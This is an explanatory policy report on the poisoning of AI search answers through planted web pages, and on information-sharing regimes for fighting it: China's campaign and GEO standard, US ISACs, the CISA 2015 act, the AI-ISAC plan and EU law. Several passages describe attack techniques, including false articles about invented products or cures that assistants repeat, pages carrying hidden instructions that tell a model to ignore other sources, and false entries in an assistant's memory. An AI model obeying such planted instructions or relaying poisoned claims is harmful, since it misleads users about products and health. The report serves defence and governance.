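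In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud had not told it promptly and suspended the company from its information-sharing partnership for six months.

The campaign's design is similar to that of the vulnerability rules, in that companies report to the state and the state decides who else is told. The campaign notices do not mention those rules, though, so they do not show that the regulator copied them. The vulnerability rules are more precise than Article 14. They set a two-day deadline, while Article 14 only requires companies to act "promptly", and they name the platform that receives the reports. A similar rule for poisoned pages would at least put the reports in one place.

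The best-known criticism of the vulnerability rules is that they give the state early knowledge of flaws that its own hackers could use. This worry is weaker for poisoned pages, which are already public and can be imitated by anyone. The ban on telling foreigners would be a more practical problem, since a Chinese company could not warn a foreign one about a page that both had indexed. The ban would do the most harm in the case of invented subjects, which Liu and colleagues saw spread to both Chinese and Western services.

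China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024, recommends a more mutual arrangement, in which developers and service providers coordinate to set up a mechanism for reporting and sharing information on risks and threats. The Ministry of State Security mentioned the framework in its April warning as one of China's existing safeguards. But the framework is not binding, and the Cyberspace Administration did not report in either of its progress notices that such a mechanism is running for poisoned pages.

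### What the campaign counted

The Administration published totals for both phases.

| Action | First phase (to 6 July) | Second phase (to 2 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, apps and other AI products dealt with | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
| Items of illegal or prohibited content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts punished | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
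| AI-related goods taken off sale | More than 1,300 | Not given |
| Open-source datasets removed | 9 | Not given |

These totals cover every kind of AI misuse in the campaign, from unregistered models to fake celebrity videos. The Administration has not said how many of the removed items were poisoned pages. The nine datasets were not necessarily poisoned, since a dataset can break the rules for other reasons.

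The September notice on the second phase describes seven types of case, none of which is data poisoning. The closest involve accounts that used AI-generated presenters to sell goods with false claims, and accounts that promoted software for running fake users that post and comment automatically. A GEO vendor could use such software, but the notice does not connect it with AI answers.

Counts of removals cannot show whether AI answers improved. Measuring that would have required asking the same services the same questions, many times each, both before and after the campaign, and the regulator has published no such comparison.

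The GEO trade seems to have survived at least the early part of the campaign. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the broadcast had mainly made the service better known. Vendors who used to offer to influence a model's answers now sold "source management" and better "cognitive accuracy" for brands. Market estimates vary too much to help judge the campaign's effect. Xiao cites one of about 250 million yuan for 2025, while Chen, in 21st Century Business Herald, cites one of more than 4.2 billion yuan for 2024.

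### Pledges and a standard from the industry

The industry had begun writing its own rules before the broadcast. According to Chen, 14 GEO-related companies launched an initiative on the development of their industry in November 2025. In February 2026, the AI Industry Alliance issued AI safety commitments on GEO, signed by ten companies that Chen does not name. In March, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology began a first round of evaluations against basic requirements for trustworthy GEO.

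The China Association of Commercial Advertising issued the most detailed rules, a five-part GEO standard, in September 2026. Search Engine Journal describes the standard as voluntary, although brands can write it into contracts and regulators can refer to it. The first part defines terms, and the second grades vendors from A to D, with a "one-vote veto". The other three cover measurement, source quality, and service conduct.

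| Measure | Who takes part | Are AI developers bound? | Duty to share poisoned sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEO industry initiative, November 2025 | 14 GEO-related companies | No sign of it in Chen's account | None reported |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments, February 2026 | 10 signatories, unnamed by Chen | Only those that signed, if any did, and only by their own pledge | None reported |
| Five-part GEO standard, September 2026 | Dozens of drafting organisations, including Zhihu, Sohu, Weibo's operator and the search company 360 | No, it is voluntary and mainly concerns vendors | None reported |

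Two provisions of the standard could still help an information-sharing arrangement. Part 5 requires vendors to keep an audit trail. If the trail records where and when each article was published, it would be a better list of a campaign's pages than any AI company could compile from its own citations. Chen and Zhu also prioritize such records and want merchants and vendors to document what they produced and where they placed it. Part 4 includes duties to correct errors. Neither provision would catch vendors who ignore the standard, and those who sell outright fabrication are the least likely to adopt it.

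The third part requires at least 30 runs for each figure a vendor reports, a rule that anyone checking a warning could also use. A developer needs about that many runs to be fairly sure of catching a false claim that appears in one answer in ten. Without such a rule, according to Xiao, staff at some vendors ask an assistant a question on several phones and keep screenshots of only the answers that name the client.

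Part 5 also bans vendors from promising "absolute control of model output", which should discourage some of the sales talk that CCTV recorded. Search Engine Journal suspects that the industry wanted to preempt stricter government rules and to distinguish respectable agencies from the poisoners.

Government AI ethics guidelines from May 2026 also bring the creation of false information through GEO within the scope of regulation, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains in *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a China Youth Daily article on data poisoning. She calls the guidelines a "soft constraint". In her view, ordinary promotion remains lawful, and the law applies once someone uses technical means to make a model produce false content.

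AI developers have mostly continued to work on their own defences. A summary on Caixin Global mentions multilayered filtering in Tencent's assistant Yuanbao and an experimental fact-checking feature in Qwen, but the summary is AI-generated and needs some caution. Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University, recommends in China Daily's *AI data 'poisoning' requires greater attention* (2026) that AI platforms issue alerts when they detect GEO poisoning, though he does not say who should receive them.

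### Allowlists and source tiers

Much of the Chinese debate is about listing good sources instead of bad ones. A blocklist excludes only the sources on it, while an allowlist admits or prefers only listed sources. The difference matters most for sources nobody has seen before. A vendor who opens new accounts for each batch of articles can evade a blocklist, but an allowlist keeps those accounts out even if nobody has discovered the campaign.

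A mistake on a blocklist hurts one honest source, whereas an allowlist puts every honest source at a disadvantage until somebody approves it, including small and new companies. According to Beijing Youth Daily, such companies buy GEO partly because AI services seldom pick them up otherwise. A strict allowlist would have kept out Apollo-9, but probably also a real wristband from a company that no approved outlet had written about.

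In Cheng's article, published two days after the broadcast, Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China suggested an allowlist of trusted sources. By June, Beijing Youth Daily was reporting a more specific proposal from people in the news industry and academia. They want the Cyberspace Administration to issue a national allowlist for AI models, similar to its list of outlets whose news Chinese websites may republish. Under the proposal, which has not been adopted, models would give preference to mainstream media.

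Source tiers are a milder version, in which a service ranks sources and demands more support for claims from the lower ranks. Zhang Dezhi, deputy secretary-general of the China Advertising Association (a different body from the one that issued the GEO standard), told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek already does this. By his account it sorts sources as follows:

- Core sources are government websites, brands' registered official websites, reports by authoritative institutions, and central media.
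- Local and trade media with a news licence serve as supporting evidence.
- Self-publishing accounts without a licence count as high-risk.

By Zhang's description, commercial claims that appear only on self-publishing accounts would call for special caution. No known statement from DeepSeek confirms this description, and the July notice mentions only DeepSeek's anomaly detection. DeepSeek did not cite Liu and colleagues' invented concept in the first week, which would fit such a system, but Qwen did not cite it either.

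Other services are making similar changes. Xiao reports that Doubao upgraded its source system in July 2026, and that GEO vendors now compete more on the grade of their sources than on the number of their articles.

The argument for authoritative sources is strongest where a competent authority exists. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee under the industry ministry, says in an AFPBB News report on "AI poisoning" that a model would give more objective answers about health supplements if it first consulted the US Food and Drug Administration, which has published reports on many of them. Pan doubts that action against GEO software will achieve much while the Chinese-language internet contains so much false information. A June 2026 People's Daily commentary similarly argues for making good data easier to obtain, so that developers depend less on material of unknown origin.

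Documents that Chen obtained from two leading GEO agencies show that AI citations are concentrated on Douyin, CSDN, Sohu and other platforms where publishing is easy. Chen also describes a September 2025 test of ten Chinese AI tools by Nandu, a media research institute, in which several tools kept recommending the same brands and cited much the same sources, including ranking sites with commercial ties. Chen gives no figure for the overlap, but if it is typical of shopping questions in Chinese, a shared blocklist and shared tiers would both be more useful for those questions than elsewhere.

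Vendors can exploit a ranking based on type of source. The top tier Zhang describes includes a brand's own website, where a dishonest company can publish false test results as easily as anywhere else. Licensed media also sell space. One GEO vendor told Beijing Youth Daily that it pays for space on trade and local media websites because models give regular media more weight. Higher weights for licensed media would make such placements more valuable. A little-known liquor brand reached several AI top-ten lists after small websites announced that it had outscored Moutai, the most famous brand in the business. Tiers would probably have prevented this, but perhaps only until the brand paid to appear on a higher-ranked website.

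A national list would also favour media that the Chinese state runs or licenses. The Cyberspace Administration, which would draw it up, handles censorship as well as combating fraud, and the Ministry of State Security's warning lists attacks on the Party as poisoning alongside fake reviews. Such a list could exclude accurate criticism of the government. Some Chinese AI work already uses accuracy as only one of several criteria. A data annotator told China Youth Daily that his team scores training data on grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy, and that it looked for official sources after foreign models had given "ambiguous" answers on ethnic questions.

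Some supporters of the idea stand to gain from it. Wang Sheng of People's Daily Online told Beijing Youth Daily that the aftermath of the broadcast was good news for the media, because models would prefer carefully checked sources and media companies would no longer have to depend on traditional advertising. His organisation is building an alliance to supply "mainstream values" data to AI developers. In a Party newspaper, Xiao proposes an alliance of Party media. These supporters may still be right about low-quality sources, but their interest is a reason to ask for evidence that the approved outlets are more accurate on the questions concerned, and none of them offers any.

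The objection applies less to a list for one subject, such as Pan's example, because outsiders can judge whether a drug regulator is competent on supplements. It also applies less to a blocklist of individual pages if each entry identifies the false claim and the evidence against it, because the publisher then has a specific finding to dispute, which it wouldn't have if it were merely left off an allowlist.

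## Cybersecurity sharing centres and the laws that protect them

In China's campaign, companies report to the regulator, which decides who else needs to know. American companies have been able to warn one another of attacks more directly since 1999, through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A 2015 federal law protects them from some lawsuits over these warnings. Both the centres and the law deal with threats to computer systems, such as break-ins and malicious software. A page that only makes a false claim probably falls outside the law's definitions, so AI companies that warned one another about it could not count on the same protection.

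### How an ISAC works

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting critical infrastructure such as banking, electricity and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the government often learned of an attack only if the victim reported it. A public white paper explained the directive (Clinton Administration, 1998). According to an abstract from the Office of Justice Programs, officials were to encourage the creation of a centre that would gather and analyse information from private companies, then pass it to industry and to a threat centre run by the FBI. The plan was for a single centre, but industries set up their own, starting with the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which financial companies set up in 1999.

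FS-ISAC is a non-profit organisation that banks, insurers and other financial companies pay to join. New members agree to rules on handling the information they receive. If a member bank finds a fake login page aimed at its customers, an analyst there can submit the page's address and a description of the attack, either under the bank's name or anonymously. The bank may prefer anonymity so that its rivals, customers or regulators don't learn of the attack.

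The centre's analysts then check the report, compare it with others and add advice on how to respond. They send members an alert with a Traffic Light Protocol label, which limits who it may be shared with. FS-ISAC, unlike the Chinese regulator, cannot order members to act, so each one decides what to do. One bank may block the address, while another searches its records to see whether any employee has visited the page.

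Anonymity would be harder to preserve in a centre for AI search. A useful warning about a poisoned page includes the question and the false answer, and the answer's style or format may reveal which service wrote it. The list of cited pages could also identify the sender, because services cite such different sources.

### What the 2015 act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the government's own exchange, are both abbreviated CISA. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Gary Peters has accused the chairman of his committee of confusing the two.

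The act allows, but does not require, companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), lists the main kinds of indicator. They include signs that somebody is probing a system for weaknesses, ways of defeating a security control, security vulnerabilities, the channels through which attackers control infected machines, the harm from an attack, and any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat that companies may lawfully disclose. The act also lists methods of tricking a legitimate user into helping the attacker, which covers phishing. A defensive measure is an action or technique, such as a filter rule, that detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

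Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person, unless the information is directly related to the threat. For example, the company can share a phisher's email address but must usually remove the names of the customers the phisher wrote to. It can remove this information by hand or with software.

In return, companies get several protections, which Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises:

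- Private companies that exchange threat information are exempt from antitrust liability for the exchange.
- Companies are protected from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems for security purposes and over disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- Nobody can obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information or other public-records laws.
- Companies do not lose legal privilege or trade-secret protection by sharing.

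The act also limits what federal agencies may do with the information. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) considers it critical that the act takes precedence over other laws, because a company can then share information without first checking every state law that might forbid it.

The liability protection covers monitoring, sharing and receiving, but not everything a recipient later does with a warning. If an AI search company removed a legitimate page from its index because another member had wrongly flagged it, the company would need a different legal defence against the page's owner.

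### Whether a false page counts as a threat

The protections depend on how the statute defines a cybersecurity threat. It defines one as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that merely break a consumer service's terms of use.

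The insider who posted the articles about the Apollo-9 wristband did not break into the AI search service or change anything in its index, which held an accurate copy of what he had written. In computer security, integrity usually means that nobody has altered the data without permission. By that definition, the articles did not harm the integrity of the service's information.

The existing definitions could also be read to cover poisoned sources, because the AI's answer is itself information that a computer system processes, and the company that runs the service never agreed to let a vendor corrupt it. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership organisation through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he could make a good case that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, though he was speaking of AI in general. But this reading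 would also cover ordinary marketing. Every marketer who writes a page to influence search results is trying to change a system's output without its owner's agreement, and few people would call that a cyberattack.

The First Amendment makes the argument even harder. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to treat false statements as unprotected just because they are false. Fraud and misleading advertising are not protected, so the First Amendment might not be an obstacle for the invented wristband, but it often would be for a false page about a politician or a vaccine.

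Other forms of source poisoning fit the definition better. The table gives a reading of the statute's text, with which a court could disagree.

| What the attacker does | Does the definition cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into somebody else's website and alters a page | Yes | Changes stored information without permission |
| Hides instructions to the model in a page | Probably | Uses a weakness in the system to defeat its safeguards |
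| Adds a false entry to an assistant's notes about a user | Probably | Changes stored information without the user's permission |
| Posts a false recommendation on Reddit from an ordinary account | Probably not | May only break Reddit's terms of use |
| Publishes false articles on their own accounts or website | Probably not | Does not interfere with any system |

The last two rows include the invented restaurant, the Cactus Gravity Protocol and most of what GEO vendors sell. The act does not forbid sharing anything, so companies may still warn one another about such pages, but they would do so without its protection against antitrust claims and other lawsuits.

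### Whether the act is still in force

The act was in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress enacted it for ten years in 2015 and has since renewed it for a few months at a time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renews it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs a renewal until 30 September 2026, retroactive to the first expiry |
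| September 2026 | Congress includes it in a temporary funding bill that runs until 11 December |

Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes the September renewal and both lapses. The renewals have not updated the act for AI. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026), the February renewal changed only the expiry date, not the definitions.

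A longer renewal depends on the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that Section 1706 of the version the House passed would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Defining AI would not by itself change what counts as a threat. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a package that would combine government funding with other bills, possibly including the defence bill. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that the parties were still negotiating and that Thune hoped to release the text that weekend.

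The main opponent of a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it came with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. This dispute matters for source poisoning because a government-backed list of pages that make false claims would raise a free speech question with almost every entry, which warnings about phishing pages seldom do.

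Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the 2025 lapse appears to have had a limited effect on actual sharing. Daniel has not seen much change either, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. Such uncertainty would be a bigger problem for AI search companies, which would be starting from nothing, than for banks that have exchanged warnings for 27 years.

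### The record of the government's automated exchange

CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. Participants send indicators in STIX, a machine-readable format, and CISA passes them on without naming the sender. Software flags possible personal data for a person to review. AIS has three collections, one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for companies that have signed a closer agreement with CISA.

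*Implementation of CISA 2015*, by the congressional audit office GAO, credits the act with making such tools possible. It also says that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information before the act. ISACs had already been sharing it for 16 years, so the second claim can only be true of automated exchange with the government.

The DHS inspector general has audited AIS every two years. The table combines the yearly figures from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, with the 2016 indicator count from its 2020 audit.

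| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | Nearly 180,000 |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.73 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.41 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.58 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.04 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.89 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.81 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.05 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.28 million |

The figures in the right-hand column are not fully reliable. For 2017 and 2018 together, the 2025 audit's figures add up to 6.1 million, while the 2020 audit counted 5.4 million. The later total is higher because it adds the federal and public collections together, even though the federal collection already contained the indicators in the public one. The 2024 total is also a sum of the three collections. If the federal collection again contained the others, CISA shared about 5.3 million different items that year. The figures for 2019 and 2020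 are doubtful because, according to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), CISA staff had no direct access to the databases and the auditors could not trace the numbers back to their origin.

Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one cybersecurity platform, which joined in March of that year and supplied 89 percent of the public collection. Without its contributions, the collection would have held about 550,000 items, only slightly more than the 514,000 of the year before.

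The collapse in 2022 also had a single main cause. A federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped because of security concerns that it did not specify. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the federal collection fell from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, a drop of 96 percent. (The 2025 audit puts it at 99 percent.)

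Most participants in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program received threat indicators but shared none. Only 2 of 188 participants shared any with CISA in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018, according to a DHS OIG audit. The Cyber Threat Alliance addresses this problem by requiring every member to contribute, which AIS does not.

The inspector general blames the loss of participants largely on poor outreach. CISA paused its efforts to promote AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. But the pause cannot explain most of the decline, because half the participants had already left by 2021. Technical problems probably contributed. Many security products did not fully support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so some agencies could not load the indicators into their own tools. The programme was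 also short of staff, and in 2018 its manager spent only a fifth of her time on it.

Poor indicators gave participants another reason to lose interest. In the 2020 audit, 11 of 17 participants said the indicators lacked the context needed to choose a response. Two years later, participants complained to DHS OIG about false positives, some of which were known harmless items. CISA responded by improving an allowlist that keeps such items out of the feed. It also introduced a score that shows recipients whether other sources support an indicator.

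Opinions of AIS were better in the latest audit. The private participants who replied found it useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations the auditors asked sent a reply. Those that had stayed in AIS and replied were probably among the more satisfied.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. It reaches more organisations than those 105, because ISACs and security companies pass the indicators on to their own members and customers. The audits counted indicators and participants rather than the attacks AIS prevented, so they do not show whether it is worth the money.

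CISA sent 2,315 classified indicators to a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, because it had decided that their presumed successes did not justify the technology and staff they required.

### What happened to the state and local centre

The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Federal funding long allowed these governments to join for free. CISA cut part of that funding in early 2025 and let the rest end on 30 September 2025, the day the 2015 act first expired.

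MS-ISAC survived by charging its members. CISA said it would instead support local governments directly, through grants, free tools and its own advisers. These can help a town secure its systems, but they do not replace a centre where towns warn each other about recent attacks. Fees are most likely to drive out the smallest governments, which have few security staff and would gain most from others' warnings. A centre for AI search that relied on public money would face the same risk. If it lost that money and began charging fees, small AI search companies would be the most likely to leave.

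### Voluntary sharing in European law

Two European Union laws provide for voluntary sharing. Article 29 of the NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law, requires member states to ensure that companies covered by the directive can exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities, attackers' methods and indicators of compromise. Article 45 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, allows financial companies to exchange similar information within trusted communities.

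| | US act of 2015 | NIS2, Article 29 | DORA, Article 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may share | Any company, and the government | Companies under the directive and, where relevant, others | Financial companies |
| Protection from lawsuits | Yes, for sharing that meets the act's conditions | None in the article | None in the article |
| Competition law | Exemption for sharing threat information | No exemption | Sharing must respect competition guidelines |
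| Personal data | Companies remove what is unrelated to the threat | EU data protection law applies | EU data protection law applies |
| Duty to tell a regulator about joining | No | Yes | Yes |

The European rules allow companies to share information and set out how they should organise the sharing, but they do not offer the legal immunity that the American act does. Regulators do, however, know which arrangements exist. NIS2 covers online search engines, social networks and cloud providers, so an arrangement under Article 29 could include some AI search companies and the platforms they cite. DORA is of little use because AI companies could take part only as suppliers to the financial sector.

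European law also defines a cyber threat more broadly than the American act. The definition NIS2 uses includes any event or action that could adversely affect computer systems, their users or other people. A page that leads an AI assistant to recommend colloidal silver for coeliac disease could harm users. However, Article 29 covers only sharing meant to deal with security incidents or improve cybersecurity, and the directive defines an incident as something that compromises data or services. A false claim fits that definition no better than it fits the American idea of integrity. A European company would have a somewhat stronger argument than an American one for treating the page as a threat, but it would have less legal protection even if that argument succeeded.

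### What depends on agreeing on what an attack is

Much of what an ISAC does would work for false pages even without an agreed definition of one. AI companies could verify members, run a secure channel, label messages and hide the sender's name as far as the content allows. Human analysts could also write alerts about doubtful cases, because they can set out the evidence and let recipients decide.

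Automated exchange depends much more on a shared definition. A bank's firewall can automatically block phishing addresses from a feed because the bank and the sender mean the same thing by phishing. If one AI company reported only invented products while another also reported exaggerated reviews, a third company could not safely let its software act on both companies' reports. AIS had trouble with false positives and missing context even though its participants mostly agreed on what malware was.

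Corrections also need a common standard. CISA could add items to its allowlist because specialists could establish that they were harmless. But the publisher of a disputed article about a food supplement may never agree with the company that listed the article, so the centre would need a procedure for deciding between them.

The rule on personal data raises a similar difficulty. It lets members keep personal details that are directly related to a threat. The name on a publishing account can be the best clue to a paid campaign, but the act gives members no basis for sharing that name if the campaign is not legally a threat.

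AI companies could avoid some of these problems by first sharing reports of hidden instructions and hacked pages, where they largely agree on what counts as an attack and the act's protection probably applies. The planned American AI-ISAC could handle these reports much as existing centres handle phishing. Reports of invented products could follow if members agreed on what proof to require, such as evidence that the manufacturer does not appear in company registers. Misleading but partly true promotion, which makes up much of the GEO trade, would remain the hardest case.

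## The US plan for an AI information-sharing centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration called for a national AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). As far as is publicly known, the government had not opened it by early December 2026. In the meantime, American companies can report attacks on AI systems through a channel that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, set up six months before the proposal.

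### The playbook of January 2025

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) tells companies how to report AI security incidents and vulnerabilities through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the agency's partnership with industry and other governments. Federal agencies, foreign partners and companies helped prepare it, partly by rehearsing their response to an invented incident in two exercises in 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that took part.

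Reporting is voluntary. Partners report by email or through an encrypted web form, and companies outside the partnership may also report by email. CISA staff sort the report, check it, remove identifying details and add what they know from other sources. They can pass it to companies, federal and local agencies, and foreign governments, within the limits of its Traffic Light Protocol label. CISA may also notify victims, publish a warning, share ways of detecting the attack, or work with others to disrupt the attacker's infrastructure. Regulators cannot use the information for enforcement if the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects it.

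This process works better for a server that controls infected computers than for a page with a false claim. CISA's analysts can establish what the server does, but they would need a doctor or a drug regulator to assess a claim about a cure. Disrupting the page would mean getting someone to remove speech, and a federal agency that pressed for this would face the free speech objections that have already held up the 2015 act.

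There is no known public count of the reports CISA has received under the playbook, so it is unclear how much companies use it.

### One poisoned page on the form

The playbook includes a nine-part checklist. Suppose an AI search company finds a real website like the one Lasso Security's researchers built, which offers gluten-free recipes and claims that colloidal silver heals coeliac disease. The company's assistant has repeated the claim to users. The table shows how the company might fill in the checklist.

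| Part of the checklist | What the company could enter | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Suspicious activity, with a level of confidence | The confidence level is about malicious activity, not about whether a claim is false |
| First detection | Domain, dates, screenshots of the answer | The attacker did not break in, so there is no access route to describe |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Nothing | The attacker used no software flaw |
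| Affected AI systems | Assistant, model name and version | There are fields for training data but none for the search index or the retrieved pages |
| Affected users | People with coeliac disease, the severity of the harm, an estimate of how many saw the answer | Little |
| Broader impacts | Where the false information came from | Most fields concern stolen data and movement through a network |
| Mitigations | Removal of the site from the index | Little |
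| Attribution | The site's owner, if known, and the technique | The owner may believe the claim |
| Technical data | The user's question and the false answer | The field is for an "adversarial prompt", but an innocent user wrote this one |

The company could fit most of the useful facts on the form, and CISA accepts incomplete reports. But recipients would also need the evidence that the claim is false, and to know how often the assistant repeated it when the company asked the same question again. The form has no place for either. The company could add them as free text, but software cannot easily sort that.

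The playbook's scope is a bigger obstacle. It excludes "AI safety topics", including risks to human life and health, and refers companies to their own procedures for those. The false cure is worth reporting because it could hurt somebody, but CISA could reasonably treat it as a safety matter for the same reason. The playbook also confirms that the 2015 act protects information about AI only if it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, and a page that only makes a false claim probably does not qualify.

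The form would work much better if the same page also contained hidden instructions telling the model to ignore every other source. The company could enter those instructions as the adversarial prompt, together with the model's response, and identify the technique using a standard catalogue of attacks on AI. The act's protection would probably also apply.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

The administration proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, was to lead the work with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan, the centre would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a particular technology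 rather than an industry or a level of government.

"AI-security threat" could mean an attack on an AI system or an attack that uses AI. Cybersecurity Dive's examples of what the centre might handle include both: vulnerabilities in AI models, and sophisticated phishing and autonomous malware that use AI. Source poisoning is an attack on AI systems, so an AI-ISAC that dealt mainly with AI-assisted hacking would do little about it.

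On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, then the head of CISA's cybersecurity division, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" between government and industry about the centre, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. A draft memo with several options was circulating among officials, and he knew of no timeline. Officials still had to decide how far government or industry would lead the centre.

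Later news about federal AI policy has been about other bodies, and no announcement of the centre's members, budget or rules is known. It is therefore not yet clear whether the centre would accept a report of a poisoned page.

A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced in October that the organisation had opened in Florida, at the headquarters of the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a body for information-sharing organisations. It promises to share intelligence on threats and defences and to teach good practice in AI security. Two former DHS officials were due to speak at its launch webinar, but it is not the centre in the Action Plan. That centre was still a draft memo more than three months after the announcement. Companies should check which AI-ISAC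 is meant before sending anything confidential.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The government moved much faster on a different kind of AI threat information. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. Six weeks later the White House announced it as Gold Eagle. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the Treasury, DHS and the Pentagon run it together, and that AI companies, security firms, banks and utilities will use it to coordinate their work. Taking part is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

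Gold Eagle deals with the glut of duplicate reports that builds up when several companies use AI models to check the same program and find the same flaws. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the Gold Eagle software takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases on the agency's existing disclosure platform, so that engineers can arrange a fix.

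A register of poisoned pages would need the same functions, but Gold Eagle could not simply run it. Engineers can reproduce a software flaw, and the program's maker can repair it for everyone, but a false page may not involve a software flaw at all. Duplicates would also be harder to spot, because the software would have to match claims instead of addresses.

The White House has not published a list of participants. An official told reporters that the participants were open-source software partners and infrastructure companies. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that they include leading AI developers and makers of open-source AI models. Outsiders cannot tell how many participants run an AI search service.

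### ANCHOR-CI and the missing legal protection

For nearly two decades, American infrastructure companies discussed threats with the government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains that CIPAC had a council for each industry, matching councils of government officials, and one council that worked across sectors. CIPAC was exempt from some rules for federal advisory committees, including the rule that meetings be open to the public.

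Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. A policy brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that some industries then reduced contact with the government. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings until DHS could restore legal protection. This is some of the clearest evidence that legal protection affects what companies tell the government, although the abrupt end of the councils may also have damaged trust.

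DHS announced the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), at the start of July 2026. It consists of sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director (Rural Health Information Hub, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience*, 2026). It can operate for two years at first, and the secretary may extend it (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, 2026).

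Companies had hoped that ANCHOR-CI would keep CIPAC's liability protections. Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association had told Congress that these were critical to open discussion, CyberScoop reported. *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, from Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing centre, explains that CIPAC let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory risk, and that the DHS filing for ANCHOR-CI omits this protection. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

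The omission matters more for source poisoning than for ordinary hacking. The 2015 act still protects a company that shares a hacker's server address, at least while Congress keeps renewing it. The act protects particular kinds of information, whereas CIPAC, as Health-ISAC describes it, protected people taking part in a discussion. Under similar terms, competitors might have been able to share information about a vendor of false product reviews, even though the reviews were not indicators. Under ANCHOR-CI they would have neither protection.

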